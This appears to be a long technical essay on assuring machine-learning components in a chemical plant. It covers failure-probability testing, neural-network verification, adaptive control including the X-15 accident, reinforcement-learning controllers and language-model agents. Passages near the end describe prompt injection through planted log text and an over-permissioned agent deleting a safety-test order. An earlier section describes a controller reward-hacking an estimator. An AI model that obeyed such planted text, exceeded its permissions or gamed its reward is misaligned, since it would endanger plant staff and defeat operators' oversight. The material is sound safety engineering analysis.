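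This translation is difficult even when the plant-level target is a clear number. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Under the safety analysis, the trained component may fail with a probability of at most 0.0002 per flight, and it decides from 12 successive images. Suppose, to simplify Pai's scheme, that one detection in 12 were enough. If misses were independent, the network could miss 49% of images and still meet the target, because 0.49¹² is about 0.0002. But if glare on the sign made it miss either all 12 images or none, which is the same common-cause problem as with the paired trips, it could miss only 0.02% of images.

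Data management comes next. The data must be relevant to the intended use, complete enough to cover it, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. For the estimator, this could mean using only batches made in this vessel, covering all four seasons, correcting the sampling times, and including far more blocked-jacket batches than the plant's history contains. The team divides the data into separate sets for training, the developers' own tests and verification.

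In model learning, the developers choose a type of network and its settings, record their reasons, then train candidates and test them using their own test set. In model verification, independent testers use the third set, which the developers have not seen, along with cases chosen to probe the network's limits and formal proofs where possible. If the network fails, the team collects more data, retrains the network or reconsiders the requirements.

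In the deployment stage, the model is installed in the plant and the two are tested together. Hodge and colleagues also include in this stage monitors that check whether design-time assumptions still hold, and a plan for responding to their alerts. For example, if a temperature sensor fails, the operators might have to ignore the estimator and wait for laboratory results.

AMLAS makes it much harder to overlook an assumption, but it takes the requirements allocated to the component as correct and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. In HSE's incident figures, specification was the most common primary cause. AMLAS also does not fix how much evidence is enough. Hawkins and colleagues suggest detecting people with an accuracy of 0.93 as an example of a performance requirement. If every error were a missed person, such a component would fail on 7% of demands, which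 is within the SIL 1 band.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate check, called out-of-distribution detection, can compare each input with the training data before anyone relies on the output. The check needs to consider combinations of sensor readings as well as whether each one is within its normal range. In the reactor, temperature and pressure normally rise together, so a temperature well above average and a pressure well below average may never have occurred together in training, even if each reading is ordinary on its own.

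One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for such correlations. Suppose the correlation between temperature and pressure is 0.95. The distance is 1.5 if both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 9.5 if temperature is 1.5 above and pressure is 1.5 below. Another method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. According to Hodge and colleagues, the SMIRK project used this approach.

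These detectors work best on inputs that are very different from the training data. Inputs that differ only slightly are harder to detect and can still lead to dangerous errors. Concept drift may go undetected because the readings themselves can look normal.

False alarms are the other difficulty. The estimator produces 1,440 estimates a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar inputs would raise about 14 false alarms daily. If one input in 10,000 were unfamiliar and the detector caught 95% of those, it would raise a justified alarm about once a week, and 99% of its alarms would be false. Operators would soon learn to ignore it. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar inputs through.

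Hodge and colleagues also criticise studies that treat "unfamiliar" as "unsafe". A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may flag a black ceiling, even though the colour has no bearing on its task. Conversely, a network can be badly wrong about an input that resembles its training data. Engineers cannot test a detector on every kind of unfamiliar input, and its measured performance depends heavily on which ones they choose. A detector is useful evidence only if the safety case specifies what it should detect, how often it may miss, and what the plant does after an alarm.

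### Proving properties of a network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network obeys a limit for every input in a range, much as model checking does for written logic. A very small network shows how. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The function max(0, ...) replaces negative values with zero, and many real networks consist mostly of units that apply it. Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

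A quick method bounds the output by calculating a range for each value in the network in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does *h*₂, which means *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. It adds the largest *h*₁, which needs *x*₂ = 0, to the largest *h*₂, which needs *x*₂ = 1, and no single input can meet both conditions.

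Case-splitting avoids this. Each unit is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving zero. Within each combination, *y* is a simple sum:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 1, so of these two methods only case-splitting proves the limit of 1.5. But the number of cases to check doubles with every unit, so a network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

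Practical tools therefore bound each unit by a straight line instead of a bare range, and split only where they must. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. That is just enough to prove this limit, but proving a limit of 1.2 would still require splitting.

An annual competition tests such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,373 problems in the main track, involving 467 networks. Each problem gives a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool must either prove that the condition holds for the whole range or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the condition in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck came second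 with 3,108, and its team built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Some of these problems resemble industrial ones. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, and seven tools solved all 62 problems about them. Three tools also solved all 186 problems about a family of 300-unit networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with about two minutes for each problem. Some of those problems took days when researchers first set them.

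Verification tools still fail on many harder problems. The best tool solved 38 of 60 problems that the organisers chose for difficulty, which involved image classifiers of moderate size. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but it had only 18 problems, some of which let only one pixel vary. Provable robustness can also be much lower than ordinary accuracy. One classifier, trained to make proofs easier, labelled 84% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% that the label would stay correct when each pixel changed by up to two brightness steps.

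Verification tools can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Organisers can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they have no such check for a claim that a property always holds. They hope eventually to require proofs that another program can verify. Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed computer rounds its results.

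The larger restriction is that a tool can prove only properties that someone can specify. It could prove that the estimate never exceeds 100%, or that it changes by less than 2 points when one temperature reading changes by 1 °C. It cannot prove that the estimate is right, because nobody can write down the correct concentration for every set of readings. Most of the competition's image problems have the same limitation. A proof establishes that the label stays the same for images close to one known image, which provides little information about a new image.

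### How many failure-free tests are enough?

For everything that engineers cannot state as a property, they depend on testing. The number of tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose a component fails on a fraction *p* of demands. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, the engineers need enough tests that a component as bad as *p* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C* gives:

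*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure. At this confidence, the number is close to 3/*p*. If one test fails, they need about 4,700 tests in total to support the same claim. If they fix the fault by retraining, they have a new network and must start again with new test data.

Independence is hard to achieve. The estimator's 1,440 daily outputs do not count as 1,440 independent tests, because readings a minute apart in the same batch are nearly identical. If each batch counts as one test and the plant makes 300 batches a year, 2,995 tests take about ten years.

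The tests must also be representative. Pai defines a model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of the inputs it gets wrong, so the figure depends on both the network and its operating environment. Suppose 5% of batches use a second supplier's raw material, and the estimator fails on 2% of those and on no others. Its overall failure probability is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If the plant moves entirely to that supplier, the same frozen network's failure probability rises twentyfold to 0.02.

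For a function that acts continuously, SIL 3 requires a rate below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years. A thousand identical plants could accumulate that much experience in 3.4 years, but it would count only if their conditions matched those of the plant being assessed and nobody changed the network in the meantime.

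Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, set out this limit for ordinary software in 1993, before neural networks were used in safety functions. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for someone with no other evidence, a failure-free run gives only about even odds of another failure-free run of the same length. Design and review methods help to supply the missing evidence for ordinary software, but they are harder to apply to a network whose behaviour nobody specified.

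### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian methods take into account what the engineers knew before the tests began, which the calculation above leaves out. The engineers express their initial belief about the failure probability as a distribution, called a prior, and update it with each result. If the prior treats every failure probability as equally likely, 2,994 failure-free tests give a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.001, almost the same result as before. If good evidence from similar plants justifies a prior equivalent to 2,000 failure-free tests, they need only 994 more.

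The saving comes entirely from the prior, so the safety case has to justify that prior. It must show that the earlier network was similar enough to the new one, that it ran under matching conditions, and that someone could have noticed its failures. Buncefield's switch shows how easily a period without reported failures can be worthless as evidence. Retraining also weakens the link between the networks, because a new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled well.

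Plants can safely gather further evidence by running a network in shadow mode, recording its outputs without acting on them. The estimator suits this because laboratory results later show whether its outputs were right. But *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that the usual Bayesian model is rarely adequate for learned components, because it assumes independent trials and a single failure probability for all conditions. A vision system that works in clear weather may fail in heavy rain, and a failure rate pooled across all conditions hides this when most of the records come from clear days.

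Their method divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain or no rain and day or night, keeps a separate estimate for each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. It also tracks how much of each estimate rests on data. With two possible outcomes and the usual setting, the uncertainty is 2 / (number of records + 2), so it is 0.2% for a situation with 998 records and 20% for one with 8. For the reactor, this would show at once that the estimator had hardly any records with the second supplier's material.

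The method still treats the failure probability as roughly constant within each situation, and someone still has to choose the conditions that define the situations. If nobody thought to include a condition, such as the age of the catalyst, its effect would be averaged away as before. Adding conditions also leaves fewer records for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions make 8 situations, but ten make 1,024, and a plant with 300 batches a year would have no records for most of them.

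## What changes when a component keeps learning in service?

Adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that adjust themselves, dates from the 1950s, long before neural networks reached factories. Engineers in the field have already encountered some of the problems that the reactor's setpoint controller would have.

### Adjusting a controller from its own error

A PID controller corrects the temperature, and an adaptive controller also corrects itself. Engineers first specify how the temperature should respond to a new setpoint. The controller compares the actual response with the desired one and changes its gains, the numbers that multiply its inputs, to shrink the difference. A simple rule for one gain is:

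change in gain per minute = −*γ* × error × signal

The error is the actual temperature minus the desired one, the signal is what the gain multiplies, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the gain multiplies a setpoint increase of 2 °C, the reactor is 0.5 °C above the desired response, and *γ* is 0.02. The gain then falls by 0.02 per minute, and the heater responds less strongly. If the reactor is below the desired response, the gain rises.

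This controller learns in service, even though an engineer wrote the rule by which it learns.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space and back in about 12 minutes. In the thinnest air its tail surfaces had almost no effect, while in dense air a small movement could turn it sharply. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, which moved the tail in proportion to the difference between the commanded and actual rates of rotation. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain (the ratio of tail movement to that difference) until the system began to oscillate slightly, an early sign of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. It could therefore use a high gain in thin air and a low one in dense air without measuring the air.

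The method depended on detecting that small oscillation. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide it, so the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum while the aircraft descended into dense air. Large pilot commands could also overload the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then rose when it should have fallen.

On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the sequence of events in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Starting a minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams lost control and entered a spin, then came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed. The aircraft started to break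 up 17 seconds after that.

In this NASA account, the adaptive controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft, but the controller did not start the accident. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment. Ground control kept assuring Adams that the flight looked good, and could very likely have saved it by aborting when the malfunctions appeared. Adams was also supposed to switch off the adaptive controller when he changed to manual control, and doing so would probably have prevented the oscillations. A caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes the crash only to a "non-robust adaptive controller".

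In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. A modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight, and they concluded that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely. One simulated failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. They had no recorded flight data, and their simulated aircraft with the original controller never recovered from the spin, whereas the real oscillations began after Adams had recovered.

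### A stability proof that did not cover real plants

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers that use their own error to adjust themselves would remain stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew roughly how many lags separate the controller's output from the measurement. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these controllers can become unstable when the real plant has a few more lags than assumed.

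The simulated plant behaved almost exactly like a simple one with a single lag of one second, but it also had a fast extra response that died out in a fraction of a second. The designer's model omitted this response. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the setpoint and one on the measurement. *K* is the strength of the measurement gain, so a larger *K* means a stronger correction. In the designer's model, no value of *K* is too high, but a standard stability calculation shows that oscillations grow on the simulated plant once *K* exceeds about 17. The simulations started with *K* at 0.65.

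Small disturbances are enough to push *K* that far. Suppose the plant is holding its setpoint, and count every temperature as a deviation from it. The desired deviation is zero, so the measured deviation is also the error, and the adjustment rule becomes:

change in *K* = *γ* × (measured deviation)²

The update to *K* uses the squared error, which is never negative, so sensor errors of +0.3 °C and −0.3 °C both raise *K*. In one simulation, the output appeared to settle into a small steady ripple while *K* kept rising, until the loop became unstable. With half the disturbance, the loop still became unstable, but it took about four times as long.

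The two gains can drift together because a constant setpoint provides too little information to determine both. Many pairs of gains hold the same temperature equally well. This is the situation in a reactor that stays near 60 °C for hours.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. Later designs restrict the gains. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a method called projection, which stops an adapted parameter at the boundary of an approved range. It gives a robustness result for linear plants whose internal states the controller can measure. In the example above, a ceiling of 10 on *K* would have prevented the instability, but choosing 10 rather than 20 requires enough knowledge of the omitted dynamics. The X-15's gain also had a ceiling,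 which was suitable in thin air but far too high in dense air.

The counterexample also shows why an adaptive loop is harder to test. Engineers need to establish the stability of a linear loop with fixed gains only once, because later disturbances do not change it. In an adaptive loop, stability depends on which setpoints and disturbances the loop encounters.

### Evidence that expires

The reactor's setpoint controller has thousands of parameters, compared with two in Rohrs's controller. If it updates them every night using the day's readings, the first update replaces the version that passed the acceptance tests, and each later version runs for 24 hours.

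Under the failure-free testing formula, 24 hours without a dangerous failure supports a claim of fewer than about one failure in eight hours, at 95% confidence. Even SIL 1 in continuous mode would need 300,000 failure-free hours. Counting batches instead of hours supports an even weaker claim, because the plant makes about one batch a day, and a single good batch rules out only a failure probability above 95% at the same confidence.

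These figures are too pessimistic because they assume each version is entirely new, when Tuesday's controller closely resembles Monday's. Engineers can try to apply evidence from one version to the next by limiting the size of each update. Suppose no daily update may change any setpoint by more than 0.1 °C. A setpoint could still move 3 °C in a month and 36 °C in a year while the controller passes every daily comparison. Engineers therefore have to compare each new version with the last fully assessed one, and once the controller reaches the limit on total change from that version, learning must stop until another version is fully assessed.

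More experience does not necessarily make the controller safer in rare conditions. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that continual reinforcement can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical cases. The setpoint controller may have been trained in a simulator with a blocked cooling jacket. A year of ordinary batches, each adjusting the same parameters, could then worsen its response to a blockage, and nobody would find out until a jacket blocked in service.

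### Learning from a live reactor

A component that learns from the process it controls also influences what it can learn. If the setpoint controller usually selects 64 °C, most of its new data will be about that temperature. If it tries 58 °C on a day when the raw material is poor, it will record a bad result and avoid 58 °C, so it may never collect the data that would correct its estimate. An overestimate of how well 66 °C works is more likely to be corrected, because the controller will run at that temperature and record the poor results, provided that doing so causes nothing worse.

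The setpoint controller also affects other components. The concentration estimator learned from batches run at about 60 °C. If the controller moves the plant to 66 °C, the estimator will be outside its operating domain, even though it is frozen.

A reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results are uncertain in order to find better ones. This is called exploration, and on a real plant it can be dangerous. Suppose a controller chooses a new temperature setpoint every ten minutes by adding normally distributed random variation, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, to its current best setpoint of 62 °C. Engineers consider 68 °C the highest safe setpoint. Each choice has a 0.135% chance of exceeding that limit, which at 144 choices a day means about once every five days.

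A limit on the setpoint can reject every proposal above 68 °C, but it cannot exclude dangerous sequences of permitted setpoints. Several hours at an unusually low temperature would leave more unreacted material in the vessel. If the controller then moved to 67 °C, that material could release heat faster than the jacket removes it. The limits therefore also need to cover how fast the setpoint may rise and how much unreacted material the vessel holds.

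One formal approach to safe exploration is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learner maximises its reward while keeping the expected total cost, a separate measure of harm, within a limit (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*). Because the limit applies to the average, a single batch can far exceed it. If the limit is one minute above 70 °C per batch, a controller can meet it by spending 100 minutes above that temperature in one batch out of every 100 and none in the other 99.

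If the reward is a poor measure of what people want, learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well through behaviour its designers did not intend. The setpoint controller's reward includes the value of the product, which the controller gets from the concentration estimator. Suppose that at 67 °C the true yield falls by 2 percentage points, but a side product makes the estimator read 5 points too high. At $100 a point, the controller records a gain of $300 on a batch that has lost the company $200. It will make more such batches, and the inflated readings could lead operators to release material before it has finished reacting.

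A frozen controller may also have learned to exploit a flaw, for example in its simulator, but that behaviour is already present when engineers test the controller. A controller that keeps learning in service can learn to exploit one months after the tests.

### Learned controllers in working plants

The best-documented chemical plant to use reinforcement learning avoided most of these problems because its controller did not learn on the plant itself. The plant, run by ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. PID and more advanced conventional control had not worked for this task.

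Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, describes how the companies introduced the controller. They first trained it in a simulator built from plant data. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Yokogawa said its algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials. Engineers examined the controller's behaviour after training and returned to training if they could not explain it. For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

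The controller first ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or off-specification product. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators were nervous at first, and several phoned during the run to ask if they could stop the controller because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and ran stably through a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. The controller has now been in use for more than four years.

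Although Yokogawa calls the model "self-learning", it learned on the simulator and appears to have been frozen in service. After a maintenance shutdown in 2022, Yokogawa installed a new version that its engineers had modified using plant data, and staff said they could return to the current model if the next one did not work. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) instead describes the model as resuming after a shutdown without retraining, but in both accounts the model did not update itself.

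The operating record is encouraging but small by the standards of functional safety. Four years is about 35,000 hours. If one version had run throughout without a dangerous failure, that would support a claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per roughly 11,700 hours. SIL 1 in continuous mode requires a rate about nine times lower. Replacing the model makes the earlier hours weaker evidence about the current version. All the detailed accounts come from the supplier, its customer or publications working with them. ENEOS never relied on the controller as the only safety barrier, so it did not need evidence that strong.

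Google's data-centre cooling is closer to learning in service. In 2018 the company announced that a learned controller was running the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the software chose among those that met its safety constraints. The local control system checked the settings again before applying them, and operators could take over. Google reported that energy savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gained data. That improvement implies repeated retraining, so the nine-month record covers a series of models.

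Other researchers limit the learning component to a narrower task. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve operation recipes, which typically consist of ramps and constant holds, each lasting until a condition is met. An engineer can read such a recipe before a batch starts. So far the evidence comes from a simulation of an industrial polymerisation reactor.

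### The case for adapting

Freezing a controller also has risks, because the plant keeps changing. Suppose the reaction at 66 °C releases heat at 80 kilowatts, and the clean cooling jacket can remove 100. Over two years, scale builds up inside the jacket and cuts its capacity to 75. If a frozen controller keeps the setpoint at 66 °C, the reaction will then produce more heat than the jacket can remove. A controller that learned from recent batches might have detected the cooling valve opening further each month and lowered the setpoint.

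The X-15 provides evidence in favor of adaptation. Its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and the controller still worked when engineers added pods to the wing tips and when a coating made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. An X-15 pilot judged the adaptive system far superior to the fixed-gain system outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But NASA found that pilots rated the two systems similarly in most other phases of flight.

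At ENEOS, a controller that did not adapt itself handled summer, winter and daily changes in its raw material. Feedback corrects for many changes without learning, and a frozen controller can respond to others, such as jacket scaling, if engineers include a measure of them among its inputs.

Adaptation is most useful when conditions change faster than people can retrain and check a controller. Air density around the X-15 aircraft changed within seconds, too fast for this. Scale in a cooling jacket builds up over months, so engineers have time to prepare a new version of the controller, test it and install it during a shutdown.

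### AMLAS-RL

The original AMLAS method relies on a fixed set of labelled examples, which a reinforcement learner doesn't have. Imrie and colleagues' adaptation, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but replaces the datasets with separate plans for training, the developers' own tests and independent verification. The developers must also record the reward function so that reviewers can look for ways to exploit it. Testers judge whole sequences of actions because a single action is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

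The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions. The verifiers ran ordinary trials from random positions and targeted trials that began close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Required | Developers' tests (1,000) | Random verification (500) | Targeted verification (250) |
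|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted trials, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. Equivalent targeted trials for the reactor would start simulated batches at 70 °C with a partly blocked jacket.

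Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% would score 60.2% or better in about one of every 12 sets of 1,000 trials. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the tests report an average, and an average of 15.9 could include many missions far above 20. The reward matches the requirements only loosely. It deducts 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so 100 steps in an unsafe zone carry the same penalty as a collision.

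AMLAS-RL ends when the team has integrated a trained model into its system and tested it there. It allows further learning on physical equipment as part of training, but has no stage for a model that continues to change afterwards. For the setpoint controller, it would support the version installed on the first day. Each later version would need at least new verification and integration tests.

### Controlling updates

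Engineers can restrict a learning component to limits that they have approved in advance. For the setpoint controller, these might be a range of 56 °C to 66 °C and a maximum rise of 1 °C every ten minutes. Evidence that the reactor is safe under any sequence of setpoints within the limits remains valid after every update, because it doesn't depend on which version chose them. Producing this evidence takes substantial work, and it stops being valid when the plant changes. For example, a limit of 66 °C that was safe with a clean jacket is unsafe with the scaled one described above.

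Before installing an update, the plant can run it in shadow mode. This is less informative for the setpoint controller than for the concentration estimator, because no later measurement shows which choice was right. If the new version would have chosen 65 °C while the old one held 62 °C, the shadow run doesn't show what 65 °C would have done or what the new version would have chosen next. In the ENEOS trial, operators applied the recommendations they accepted, so the team could see their effects. That took six months, during which a controller that updates nightly would have changed about 180 times.

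Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one performs badly. It takes little effort and is worth having, but it only helps if a person or a monitor detects the problem in time. Adams had only 17 seconds between the start of the oscillations and the break-up. In Rohrs's simulations, the output looked settled while the gain drifted towards instability, so an alarm on the output alone would have come too late. The parameters should be monitored as well. Rollback also restores only the software. The vessel will still contain whatever the bad version left in it, and an old version may no longer suit a plant that has a new catalyst or a jacket fouled with scale.

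The strictest option is to treat every update as a new release. The installed controller stays frozen while a copy learns from recorded data or in a simulator. Engineers then assess, approve and install the copy, much as ENEOS and Yokogawa did. In effect, this replaces a component that learns in service with a series of frozen ones. An annual release would provide 8,760 hours of experience with each version, instead of the 24 that daily updates would allow, but the controller may be a year out of date.

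The more often a component is updated, the more likely it is that a bad version will eventually pass its tests. Suppose each candidate must complete 2,995 simulated batches without a failure. A candidate with a failure probability of 0.001 per batch still has a 5% chance of passing. That is tolerable for a single release, but if the learner produces a candidate that bad every day, about 18 a year will pass, even with new test batches each time. Reusing the same batches would be worse, because the process would favour versions that happen to suit them. A plant that updates often therefore needs stricter tests for each update than one that updates once a year.

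## What changes when the component is general-purpose?

The reactor's recipe and maintenance agent runs on a language model whose parameters no longer change, so the model itself has none of the problems of learning in service. But it has many abilities its job does not need, and these give the component more ways to do something its safety case does not cover.

### An input that can be any text

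The concentration estimator takes about a dozen numbers, and engineers can state a permitted range for each. The agent takes text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 words. Only a tiny fraction of them make sense, but that is still far too many to test, and nobody can specify exactly which ones they are.

The agent therefore has no natural operating domain. The estimator's domain follows from the vessel and the product, whereas an agent that drafts recipes for new products will receive requests that nobody has made before. If it drafts 299 test recipes without a dangerous error, this supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such recipes are dangerous. But if 2% of next year's requests involve a type of chemistry that the tests left out, the tests provide no evidence about those requests, and up to about 3% of the year's recipes could be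 dangerous.

Out-of-distribution detectors are less useful here because they compare each input with the training data, which a company that buys a language model rarely has. They may also miss a maintenance note that uses ordinary English to describe a fault that has never occurred before.

Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same request because, as CISA notes, engineers usually build randomness into language models. If one in 50 answers to a request is dangerous, three trials of that request will all produce safe answers 94% of the time.

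### Instructions hidden in data

An industrial controller keeps its program separate from its inputs. A false temperature reading can cause a wrong output, but it cannot give the controller a new task. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them.

Suppose a technician wrote in the maintenance log three years ago, "Ignore the high-temperature alarm until the new sensor arrives." An agent reading the log today might treat this as a current instruction and leave the alarm off its inspection list. The technician meant no harm, but an attacker could plant similar text in any document the agent can read, including one from outside the company, such as a supplier's. This attack is called prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the risks that AI brings to industrial plants.

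### Updates from the supplier

The company can store the estimator's parameters in a file and check that the file has not changed. But a language model often runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier can replace the model. The plant would then have a different component from one day to the next, even though neither model had learned anything in service.

Some suppliers offer dated versions of their models. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a demonstration in which language models could access four parameters on a Siemens controller. The demonstration used three commercial models, in versions dated 7 August 2025, and ran two open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a local workstation. A dated version is available only while the supplier keeps running it. A downloaded model avoids that problem, but its behaviour still depends on the instructions,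 tools and documents the plant gives it, so changes to those need the same control as software changes.

CISA advises plant owners to negotiate contracts that require disclosure of any AI features and let the operator switch them off. It also wants suppliers to warn customers about any signs that the AI can give improper advice.

### Tools that turn text into action

Because other software carries out the instructions in the model's output, the two together can act even if neither would alone. A chemist who reads a draft recipe might catch a mistake in it, but if the agent can write directly to the batch system, the same mistake could put 500 kg of the wrong material into the vessel.

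An agent's permissions therefore matter more than its assigned task. An agent that schedules maintenance needs to read equipment records and propose work orders. If engineers give it a general database login instead, it may also be able to delete the order for the high-temperature trip's yearly test. Missing one test would double the trip's average probability of failure on demand over the two years between tests, from 0.0044 to 0.0088, without any change to the trip itself.

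### Writing controller code

Using a language model to write controller code keeps the model out of the running plant. The result is a fixed-function program that engineers can review and test before installing it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested six language models on 100 tasks, such as positioning a machine or passing a workpiece from one device to another. They ran each program in a simulated plant under several conditions, for a total of 473 cases per set of programs. Easy tasks involved one basic function, medium tasks several functions of one job, and hard tasks independent jobs that shared equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had these results:

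| Type of task | Difficulty | Cases completed | Cases that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control | Easy | 73% | 2% |
| Motion control | Medium | 76% | 7% |
| Motion control | Hard | 16% | 65% |
| Material handling | Easy | 98% | 0% |
| Material handling | Medium | 93% | 2% |
| Material handling | Hard | 28% | 32% |

In a typical failure, the program signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slower than expected, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, so the mistake is easy to miss without simulating the equipment. Among cases whose programs passed a basic check of format and connections, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

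Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that add automatic checking and repair to GPT-5.5, and found no consistent improvement. In one case, the model wrote both the program and the properties used to verify it. Both made the release of a workpiece wait for confirmation that it had been received, but the simulated sensor could confirm this only after the release. The program passed verification but could never finish the job, a common-cause failure like that of two pressure sensors on one blocked pipe.

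Published success rates need careful reading. *SemaPLC* (2026) counts a program as a verified pass if it satisfies at least 80% of the required properties. A trip with ten required properties could therefore fail two of them and still pass, though the threshold may be reasonable for comparing models. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) compares programs with hidden reference behaviour at every controller cycle on 301 tasks. Its method, which uses feedback from running the code, raised the pass rate from 75% to 83%.

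These percentages will soon be out of date as models improve. Whatever the success rate, engineers can still check generated code against requirements that someone else wrote, as GSI and CERN did for their human-written safety program.

### Operating equipment

Other researchers let language models choose actions while equipment is running. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports an evaluation in which agents planned production steps for 50 plain-language requests, and 88% of the resulting sequences ran successfully and achieved their goal.

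Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, went further and gave agents control of a real air-handling plant of the kind used for industrial dry rooms. The agents had to bring the air's humidity or temperature into a target band by changing one setpoint. Every command passed through a layer of ordinary code, which checked that the setpoint was allowed in that run, the value was in range, nobody had recently changed the plant by hand, and the change was not too large or too soon after the last one.

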